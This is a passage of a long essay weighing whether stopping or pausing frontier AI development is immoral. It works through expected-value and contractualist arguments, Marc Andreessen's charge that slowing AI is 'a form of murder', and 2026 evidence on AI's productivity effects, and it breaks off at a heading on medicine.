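# Would stopping AI be immoral? The ethics of delaying a beneficial technology

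## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed stopping or slowing the development of frontier AI, mostly because they fear that later systems could escape human control. Some opponents object on moral grounds. They argue that AI will raise productivity, speed up medicine and lengthen lives, so delaying it deprives people of these benefits, and some of those people will die before it arrives. The cost of delay is the benefits people lose because a technology arrives later than it could have.

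In steps, the argument goes:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits.
2. Stopping it would delay those benefits or forfeit them.
3. Causing people to lose benefits of this size is a serious wrong.
4. Nothing on the other side outweighs that wrong.

Therefore stopping AI is immoral.

If premises 1 to 3 are all true, there is a moral reason against delay, and anyone who proposes delay has to weigh it. This is the weak version of the claim, and few people in the debate dispute it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn against slowing AI lightly, because it could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor, but they recommend that the US government prepare in case it has to. In an open letter reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies express hope for "a dramatically better future" and ask for tools to slow AI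 development if necessary. Even Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban the most advanced systems, acknowledges AI's value to science and health care, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*.

The strong version of the claim, that delay is forbidden, depends almost entirely on premise 4. Someone can accept that AI would cure cancer, that a halt would postpone the cure by ten years, and that the delay wrongs the patients who die waiting, and still favor the halt because they think continuing to develop AI would probably kill those patients and everyone else.

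Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes a full case for going faster for the sake of people alive today, but even he doesn't hold the strong version as a general rule. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks AI-driven medicine might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in that decade. His figure looks high, since at about 150,000 deaths a day the world loses some 550 million people in ten years. A one-point cut in extinction risk would prevent 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Refusing the ten-year delay would therefore still save more lives in expectation, provided that AI saved more than about 15% of those who would otherwise die (80 million out of 550 million) and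 that we count only people alive today.

Some critics of AI make a similar leap in the other direction. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi treats building something that might kill everyone as wrong in itself, though he allows that a very good reason could justify it. Without that exception, he would be reversing premise 4 and claiming that no benefit could outweigh the danger, which is just as hard to defend without saying how likely the danger is.

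### What productivity is for

Many statements of premise 1 mention productivity, or output per worker. Small differences in its growth rate have large effects over time. According to a column in The Edge Singapore, growth of 3% a year would double Americans' standard of living in 24 years, while growth of 1.5% would take 47. RealClearMarkets' *AI may well be the answer to the developed world's productivity question* (2026) adds a demographic reason to hurry: rich countries have fewer and fewer workers for each person who doesn't work, so each worker has to produce more if living standards are to rise.

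The Daily Economy's *AI Opposition* draws a moral conclusion directly from this, that people who oppose productivity-raising technologies oppose human wellbeing. The article cites Adam Smith's remark that consumption is the sole purpose of production. But the inference is too quick, because if Smith is right, higher output is good only to the extent that it reaches people as something they can use, such as income, better health, free time or a way out of poverty. The article does have a fair historical example of gains that reached people, since it credits the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution with most of the fall in absolute poverty since 1820.

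So it matters who gets the gains. Each further gain in income adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. An extra $1,000 a year changes the life of a family living on $2,000 but makes little difference to one living on $200,000. Social Europe's *The Pope should have gone further on AI* objects that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and hollowed out middle-skill work, and expects AI to do the same. The Edge Singapore's column concedes part of this. In a passage quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *Assessing AI's impact on productivity growth*, it says that real wages plummeted in some occupations and that laid-off workers struggled for years to find jobs. These points don't refute premise 1, but they mean that a forecast of growth isn't enough to predict how much welfare will improve.

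Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years. Each is one year of life weighted by how good the person's health or welfare is in it, so a drug that gives a patient ten more years at half of full health yields five. Of the benefits promised in premise 1, the medical ones translate most directly into such years and have the most emotional force. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris restates the accelerationist argument that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so if AI really can cure it, anyone who slows AI is letting people die. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer, takes the promise seriously but doubts whether AI can cure the disease.

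### What a stop would withhold

Premise 2 treats several policies with very different downsides as one. A stop is a halt with no planned end. A pause is a halt with an end date or a condition for resuming, and a slowdown lowers the pace without halting. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines a stop and a pause. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports that the act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and halt work on other advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules.

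Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the bill also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The permanent part of the ban would therefore begin earlier, and withhold more systems, than its name suggests.

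Earlier proposals were pauses. A draft from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes two of them. The first, an open letter, asked laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, a later call, sought a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, and this condition for resuming makes it a pause. The clearest example of a proposed slowdown comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in September 2026 called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up (Noahpinion, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

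*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a very high estimate of how much people would lose if AI were halted. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labor would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then be the source of nearly all further progress, and halting it would resemble halting electricity in 1880. One commenter replies that growth would still pass 5% a year if basic AI capability froze at 2027 levels, because firms would keep adapting existing systems to robotics and other uses. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) similarly argues that a halt on more powerful systems would leave today's models in use, and that researchers have barely begun to exploit them.

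Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They argue that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can all proceed without superintelligence. They also suggest that the dying preserve their brains for later revival, which is harder to accept. Barnett doubts that narrow tools would be enough. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because scanners also needed complementary industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects the big medical gains to come from general-purpose AI agents that speed up the whole economy, and he thinks the property that makes those agents useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right about that, no policy can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

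A pause might also become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment now drives much of AI's progress, that investors scare easily, and that a pause would therefore probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. This is a guess about capital markets, but it matters a good deal to the argument because a permanent stop would harm everyone who comes later, as well as the people who miss out during a pause.

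### Withholding help and doing harm

Premise 3 depends on the distinction in ordinary morality between not providing help and forcibly preventing it. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has harmed nobody, but someone who prevents an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has harmed the patient. Defenders of acceleration think a government-enforced pause is like the gunman's act, because the state would be forcibly stopping people who are trying to help.

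The comparison works only if the operation endangers nobody except the patient, who agreed to it. Suppose the surgeon's method had some chance of killing everyone in the hospital. The patient would still lose something if she were stopped, perhaps his life, but few people would call stopping her wrong. Premise 3 therefore can't be judged apart from premise 4, because whether withholding the benefit is a wrong or a sad consequence of protecting others depends on how dangerous the benefit is to produce.

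### A sure gain against a small chance of losing everything

The danger is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The catastrophe probability is the chance that advanced AI causes one. People usually weigh such a chance against other outcomes using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5.

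Suppose an island has 1,000 people, each with 40 quality-adjusted life years ahead. Building a certain machine would give each of them 2 more, but if it malfunctioned, it would kill everyone at once. Without the machine, each islander can expect 40 years. With it, at a 1% probability of catastrophe, each can expect 0.99 × 42, or 41.58 years, so building it looks better. At 5% and 10%, the expected years fall to 39.9 and 37.8, so building it looks worse. The break-even probability is 2/42, or about 4.8%.

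The arithmetic is easy, but it is unclear whether 1% or 10% is the right number for AI, and estimates vary too widely for the example to give a firm answer. Barnett calls the probability of extinction very low. Noahpinion reports a large survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the average was between 15 and 20%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if companies proceed as fast as they can, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

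How much waiting would lower that probability matters just as much. Barnett thinks waiting would hardly lower it at all, since aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer through wide use. Waiting also has dangers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban could deprive people of tools against pandemics and asteroid strikes.

The result also depends on whose years are counted. The person-affecting view considers only how an act affects people who exist or will exist whatever we do, and the island's calculation so far counts only its 1,000 residents. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who may never be born also count in full. The island might have 100,000 descendants who would live 80 years each, or 82 with the machine. Counting them makes the break-even point depend heavily on whether the islanders are considering a pause, after which their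 descendants get a safe machine, or a stop, after which nobody ever gets one.

| Whose years count | Alternative to building now | Build only if the catastrophe probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| The living | Pause or stop | 4.8% |
| The living and all descendants | Pause | 0.024%, about 1 in 4,100 |
| The living and all descendants | Stop | 2.5% |

Counting future people makes the case for a pause overwhelming, provided the pause makes the machine safe. It helps the case for a permanent stop much less, because a stop would deprive future people of the benefits too. A discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits get less weight than present ones, brings the results in the lower rows closer to those in the top row. At 3% a year, a benefit worth 100 today counts for about 5 if it arrives in a century.

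Some writers would include beings other than humans in the count. Barnett observes that AI systems that destroyed humanity could go on to build their own civilization, so the eight billion people now alive would be lost, but not necessarily all future value. *The standard case for delaying AI* uses the same point to accuse advocates of delay of speciesism. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, finds this reasoning alarming and warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

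Expected-value calculations also leave out consent. If 300 of the 1,000 islanders refuse the gamble, the totals don't change. Yudkowsky objects that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and that nobody has asked the families either. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a 35-year-old woman with a hereditary mutation, whose risk of breast cancer will reach one in four by the age of 40, finds herself hoping for delays. A patient with months to live could reasonably disagree. A pause would impose a loss on that patient without consent, just as continuing would impose a risk on the families. Whether exposing people to death is worse than withholding a rescue is a moral judgment that calculating a break-even point doesn't settle.

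The nine cases that follow address these questions. The first is Marc Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder, which depends on whether withholding a benefit can amount to killing. The second is the record of AI's effects on output and medicine up to 2026, which shows how much of the promised benefit had arrived. The third is drug approval in the United States, where regulators have long weighed deaths from delay against deaths from haste. The 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, bears on when it is worth waiting to learn more and on what economists call option value. Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, and the nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima show the harm that restraint under the precautionary principle can do. Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument concerns what follows if all future people count. Charles Jones, in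 *A.I., Growth, and Existential Risk*, asks how much extinction risk faster growth is worth when extra income matters less and less. Bostrom's 2026 model concerns the best time to launch superintelligence for the sake of people already alive. The last case, the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, includes an estimate of the losses from a single year's delay.

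## Marc Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix common causes of death "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire" (Andreessen, 2023). He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that these deaths are "a form of murder" if someone prevented the AI that would have averted them from existing.

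That is nearly all Andreessen says about it in a long essay. He doesn't estimate how many people would die or how soon AI could save them, and "any deceleration" covers a six-month pause as well as a permanent stop. He says even less about the danger of AI. He lists "existential risk" among the names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm can justify restraint before anyone has proven the harm. He calls the principle deeply immoral and claims that people invented it to block civilian nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the 1970s. Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that AI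 is not alive and wants nothing. The murder charge depends on that dismissal, because he never weighs the lives AI might save against the lives it might end.

The manifesto got a lot of attention, much of it hostile. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as a brasher attack on regulation than Silicon Valley had heard in years. It also noted that Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had invited him to a forum on AI later that month. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused him of fighting a straw man. Its headline overstates his claim, which was about slowing AI, since many regulations, such as a rule on labeling AI-generated images, would hardly slow it. Pethokoukis was warmer in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*.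 He thought the manifesto confirmed the main argument of his own new book, which Andreessen had endorsed. a16z apparently still stands by the essay. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it. Andreessen was still arguing about slowing AI that year, in a dispute with the computer scientist Emma Pierson.

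In response to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI could end. He has a decent answer to the first question, but the second is much harder for him. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a pause that covered general-purpose systems. If Barnett is right that these systems will bring most of the medical gains, the pause would have slowed medicine whether or not its supporters wanted that.

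### The same argument in medicine

Bioethicists were counting the deaths caused by delay long before 2023. Savulescu (2015), in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, imagines a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. Each year of delay in finding a cure means 100,000 more deaths, and inefficient ethics review is one cause of delay. He was defending the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had just written in an op-ed that bioethics should get out of the way of research. Pinker thought medicine already had "ample safeguards for the safety and informed consent of patients and research subjects", and he didn't want to abolish ethics review. Savulescu mostly agreed but disputed that the safeguards were ample, citing Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial. Gelsinger had a mild form of his disease, and Savulescu thinks the researchers should have enrolled babies with the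 lethal form, who had far less to lose. He wanted bioethicists to obstruct good research less and guard against bad research more, but admitted that they often can't tell which a case needs.

The philosopher John Harris made the stronger claim, in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005), that people are obliged to support medical research and even to take part in it. His reasons are the duty to prevent serious harm to others and fairness, since everyone who benefits from past research would be free-riding if they refused to contribute to more. He limits the duty to research with a realistic hope of concrete benefits. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts that research is an important social good but calls the duty imperfect. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, leaves people much freedom over when and how to fulfill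 it, so someone who sits out a particular trial hasn't wronged any particular patient. The same would be true of an AI company that slowed its own work. If the reply is right, the murder charge has little force against voluntary slowdowns, and Andreessen would have to direct it at governments that force others to slow down.

New Humanist's *Ethics of the embryo* argues that hundreds of thousands or even millions of people die each year of diseases that embryonic stem cells might treat, so no one could defend a moratorium on the research unless the dangers were "real and present." That standard is reasonable for stem cells, because a trial that goes wrong injures its own participants and doctors can then end it, but it works poorly for a danger that might become present only when it is too late to do anything about it.

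The bioethicists also attached conditions that Andreessen leaves out. When American regulators approved the first trial of embryonic stem cells in 2009, Savulescu argued in *Stem Cell Trials* that it should go ahead even though participants might die, provided that they understood and accepted the risk. Researchers also had to consider several other points, including whether the knowledge they gained could seriously harm people outside the trial. Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson had also argued that faster science makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely, and that using drugs or genetic changes to make scientists cleverer would increase this danger until somebody found a way to make people morally better as well. Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that nobody can ever ensure safety and that Persson and Savulescu overlook the harm done by delay.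 Harris and Savulescu, two of the most pro-research philosophers in the field, had agreed about stem cells, but they disagreed once the danger extended beyond the people who had volunteered for it.

### Whether a pause could be murder

In law, murder usually requires an intention to kill or to cause grave injury. Supporters of a pause may foresee that some patients will die waiting, but they don't intend those deaths. If all of those patients unexpectedly recovered, the pause would still have done everything its supporters wanted, whereas a poisoner whose victim recovers has failed.

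But American courts also convict people of murder for extreme recklessness, even when they didn't intend to kill. In 1946 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had unintentionally killed his friend in a version of Russian roulette. An accelerationist might say that legislators who know a pause will cost lives are reckless in the same way. But recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, so we would first have to know whether the pause was justified, which is the question the charge was supposed to settle. The comparison could also count against the accelerationist, because a company that trains a system it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone resembles the teenager more closely than a cautious legislator does.

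It seems fairer to read "a form of murder" loosely. Andreessen says that his enemies are "not bad people" and that he hopes to free them from bad ideas by explaining things to them. People don't usually talk about murderers this way. Read loosely, the phrase means that deaths caused by delay are killings, not just misfortunes that someone failed to prevent.

### Killing, letting die and stopping a rescuer

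Most people think killing is worse than letting die. In a 1967 paper on abortion, the philosopher Philippa Foot observed that we allow people in poor countries to starve, and that something is wrong with us for doing so, but that sending them poisoned food would be morally different. She distinguished negative duties, which forbid us to injure people, from positive duties, which require us to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. A company that decides not to build medical AI has at most neglected a positive duty.

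A legal ban goes further, since it stops someone else from helping. Jeff McMahan's 1993 paper *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* compares two cases in which a man leaps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net beneath him. In the first, the man's enemy pulls the net away, and McMahan says that the enemy has killed him. In the second, the firefighter sees two other people jumping and moves the net to catch them. The first man still dies, but the firefighter has only let him die, because the net was the firefighter's own contribution. McMahan also considers whether the aid was already working and whether it would have kept working without further effort from its provider.

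A laboratory that halts its own training runs is like the firefighter. A government that switched off a hospital's diagnostic system while patients depended on it would closely resemble the enemy. A government ban on training falls somewhere between the two. The government resembles the enemy in that it didn't provide the aid, but it is more like police stopping a truck carrying materials for a net that nobody has built and that might not hold.

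Stopping the truck is still serious. The man on the roof may have no right to a net, since nobody owes him an invention they haven't made, but he does have a claim that others not obstruct people trying to save him. Andreessen's charge is sound on this point. Barnett adds a political version of it. He holds a presumption of liberty, and he points out that governments have to coerce people to make a whole society cautious, so that caution isn't a neutral default. This puts a burden of proof on anyone who wants a ban, though governments meet that burden all the time when an activity endangers bystanders.

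How hard it is to justify stopping a lifesaving technology depends on what else the technology would do. Foot's 1967 paper contains a case that fits AI surprisingly well. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. Foot thinks the hospital may not make the gas, even though five people will die instead of one, because making it would kill a patient, while not making it would only let patients die. Now suppose an inspector forbids the hospital to make the gas. Five people die because the inspector stopped their rescue, but it would be absurd to call this murder, since the hospital had no right to save them that way.

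Foot's hospital differs from AI in two ways. First, the fumes are certain to kill, while AI only might. If the chance of a leak were one in a billion, the inspector would be wrong to intervene. Second, the people who would benefit from AI are also exposed to its dangers, as if the five patients would breathe the fumes too, so it's less clear that stopping AI sacrifices them for someone else. The hospital case can't show that a ban is right, but as in the earlier example of the surgeon, how wrong it is to block aid depends on how dangerous the aid is.

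### Deaths on the other side

Fortune's second question raises the general point that if people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then people who release it are responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose a three-year pause delays a treatment that would save a million people a year, resulting in three million deaths. If going ahead carries a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is eight million deaths. By Andreessen's standard, the developers would then be guilty of a worse form of murder than the people who wanted to pause.

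Andreessen can't easily defend his charge by appealing to the difference between killing and letting die. To count deaths from delay as killings, he has to treat that difference as unimportant, and then deaths caused by AI count just as much. If the difference does matter, deaths caused by AI count for more, because releasing a lethal system is a much clearer case of killing than delaying a cure.

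The number of deaths that slowing AI would cause is uncertain, as is the number that AI itself would cause. A defender might argue instead that the deaths from disease are certain and only the deaths from AI are speculative. People will certainly die of cancer next year, but a faster AI program might not have saved them, and how much AI had done for medicine by 2026 is an empirical question.

Barnett supports his side with a different symmetry. Nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes that the AI is extraordinarily capable. Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, involves molecular nanotechnology at least as sophisticated as living cells, and Barnett points out that such technology could just as well cure aging. So people who take the danger seriously should take the benefits seriously too. This is right, but the dangers and benefits needn't arrive together. Destroying things is often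 easier than repairing them, and a system might be able to help design a pathogen years before any system could cure aging. In that case, a pause at the right moment would avoid a good deal of danger and only delay the largest benefits.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Some critics of AI companies argue that nobody may expose other people to a risk of death without their consent, and that eight billion people haven't consented to the risk from AI. Taken literally, this principle would forbid almost everything people do. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people who live under flight paths, without asking them. A pause in AI development would also violate the principle, because sick people haven't agreed to wait for treatments that AI might help produce.

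The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable rule in his 2003 paper *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He starts from a right not to have others expose us to risk, but makes an exception when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another and all get to use the roads.

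Andreessen supplies part of a case that frontier AI would benefit the people it puts at risk. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, with the rest going to everybody else. If this holds for AI, most people would gain something. But the figure is an average for past innovations, and it doesn't show how the gains would compare with the risk for any given person. A subsistence farmer who never uses AI would face the same chance of extinction as an investor in San Francisco and gain far less. Andreessen's manifesto also defends markets by appealing to consent, since a trade takes place only if buyer and seller both benefit. That defense is in tension with imposing the risk on the farmer, who isn't a party to any trade.

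Johann Frick's 2015 paper *Contractualism and Social Risk* is more useful to the accelerationist. Contractualists hold that an act is permissible if we can justify it to each person it affects, and they compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Frick thinks we should judge those complaints by each person's prospects before we act. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about a thousand would die. Frick allows the second vaccine because it is the better gamble for every child. He would object if we knew in advance which children would die.

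Savulescu had used similar reasoning about stem cells in *The embryonic stem cell lottery and the cannibalization of human beings*. He grants for the sake of argument that an embryo is a person, and argues that killing some embryos for research might still be justified if those at risk also stand to benefit and their overall chances of living go up. He calls such killing "risk reductive".

Building AI now can be a good gamble for one person and a bad one for another. Suppose AI would bring a treatment that adds ten years to anyone's life, and that a twenty-year delay would remove all danger of catastrophe. An 80-year-old has five years left without the treatment and won't survive the delay. An 8-year-old has 75 years left without it and will get it either way. If building AI now carries a 2% chance of killing everyone immediately, the older person can expect 14.7 years instead of 5, a gain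 of 9.7. The child can expect 83.3 years instead of 85, a loss of 1.7. The older person's complaint against delay is therefore stronger than the child's complaint against building now, and on a contractualist view the number of children makes no difference. The two complaints become equal at a catastrophe probability of 10%, where each person has 8.5 years at stake. If we instead added up the years across people, with ten children for every 80-year-old, delay would be better at any probability above about 1.2%.

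This is awkward for people who assume that respect for individuals must favor caution. But it helps Andreessen only if the risk is fairly low. The example also leaves out an important complaint the child might have, which is that the developers would be killing her, whereas the delay would only let the older person die of old age.

People who might benefit from faster AI don't always favor it. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an essay on what would be lost by slowing AI, had considered the question while his wife was dying. He still concluded that the risks were too great to justify going faster, even if people like her would miss out. One man can't consent for all patients. But an elected legislature has at least some authority to decide which risks its citizens will bear, and an AI company has none, which is a reason to be more suspicious of risks that companies impose on their own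 initiative. That reason is weakened by the fact that no legislature represents the people in other countries who would share the risk.

### Would stopping AI stop nearly all growth?

Barnett makes a broader version of Andreessen's charge. Advocates of a pause often say they favor technology and growth in general, with AI as the only exception. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, the essay that likens halting AI to halting electricity in 1880, he predicts that this position will become harder to hold, because once AI drives nearly all innovation, opposing AI will mean opposing nearly all innovation. The victims of a halt would then include everyone whose life would otherwise have kept improving, as well as patients waiting for particular cures.

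Barnett also denies that the danger is new. He says the spread of farming meant the end of the world to a band of hunter-gatherers, and that in a sense they were right, because war, slavery and population replacement wiped out whole cultures. Yet the wider world went on and became richer. Barnett is glad his ancestors made that trade and is happy to make a similar one himself. But the hunter-gatherers who died out mostly didn't make it. Farmers, who expected to benefit from farming, multiplied and displaced them. Barnett can accept the risk for himself, but in his example the people who bore the risk were largely not the ones who chose it.

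The growth argument itself is better, though its strength depends on the policy. It is a powerful argument against a permanent stop if AI comes to drive most growth, but it is much weaker against a pause, which delays the gains. If governments had paused electricity from 1880 to 1885, people would have got electric light and motors about five years late, which would have been a real loss but far from the end of progress. Barnett and one of his commenters disagree about how much firms could still gain from existing systems during a pause. The commenter expects robots to take over at least 10% of manual labor by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027. Barnett doubts they will get that far with or without a pause, and says the usual proposal, limiting the supply of AI chips, would slow robotics too, because developers need the same chips to train robots.

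The best reply to Barnett, though, is that electricity is a poor comparison, because nobody in 1880 had good reason to think that power stations might kill everyone on Earth. If the leading electrical engineers had put the chance at 5%, and had thought that a few years of research could lower it substantially, waiting would have been easy to defend, even though electricity went on to power most of the progress of the following century. Pausing electricity sounds foolish now partly because we know how it turned out.

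## What AI had measurably added to output and medicine by 2026

Defenders of faster AI often describe a choice between certain benefits and a speculative danger. Programming is the best place to test whether the benefits are certain, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally check before merging it into the product. The company did not limit the use of its AI tools, so its results are probably near the top of what firms could expect.

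The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, a 109% increase. But much else changed at the company in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The estimates still vary very widely for one metric at one company with unusually good records.

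The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. They also didn't undo a larger share of their changes. But humans reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. Spending on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold per pull request. These figures don't show what the extra code was worth, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

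*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to an answer because it follows code through to release and use. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program. In the four app marketplaces studied, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total downloads and ratings did not rise with them.

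Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human attention. To see what this implies, suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight in the formula economists normally use:

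Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If H stays at 1, doubling C from 1 to 2 raises output Y by 21%, and raising C without limit increases output by only 26% in total. The equal weights are illustrative, and this ceiling would rise if AI took over more of the human work. That was already happening at the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

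It's also unclear which programmers gain from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced got the productivity gains. By contrast, He et al. found similar gains for junior and senior engineers.

### AI's share of national productivity

Programming is a small part of the economy, so even a large gain there might barely show up in national figures. US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary data in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and officials had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over a full year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business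 productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. By late 2026, output per hour was nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

AI probably accounts for little of this improvement in productivity. The Chinese journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Furman estimates that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or roughly a tenth of the improvement. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, doubts even that. He calculates that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, the part of output that more equipment and labor can't explain.

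Economists at the Federal Reserve mostly agree that AI's effect on productivity is small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Çakır Melek and Miller find that a few industries account for most of the gains (*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, 2026). Industries that use more AI grew faster, but adoption explains less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national speed-up (Kansas City Fed, full bulletin, 2026).

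Average productivity can also rise without anyone becoming more productive. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which took many workers out of farming and construction. Output per hour is relatively low in those industries, so the average across the workforce rose.

Forecasts differ much more than measurements. According to BMO Economics, Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, then cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Most private-sector economists expected 0.1 to 0.3 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 forecasts, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula but reach very different results.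 The formula multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%, for a gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Assuming that AI will do half of all work gives a far larger gain.

Workers' share of output has also fallen, reaching 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. AI may not be the cause, but when workers' share falls, the same productivity growth raises wages less.

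### What AI had done for patients

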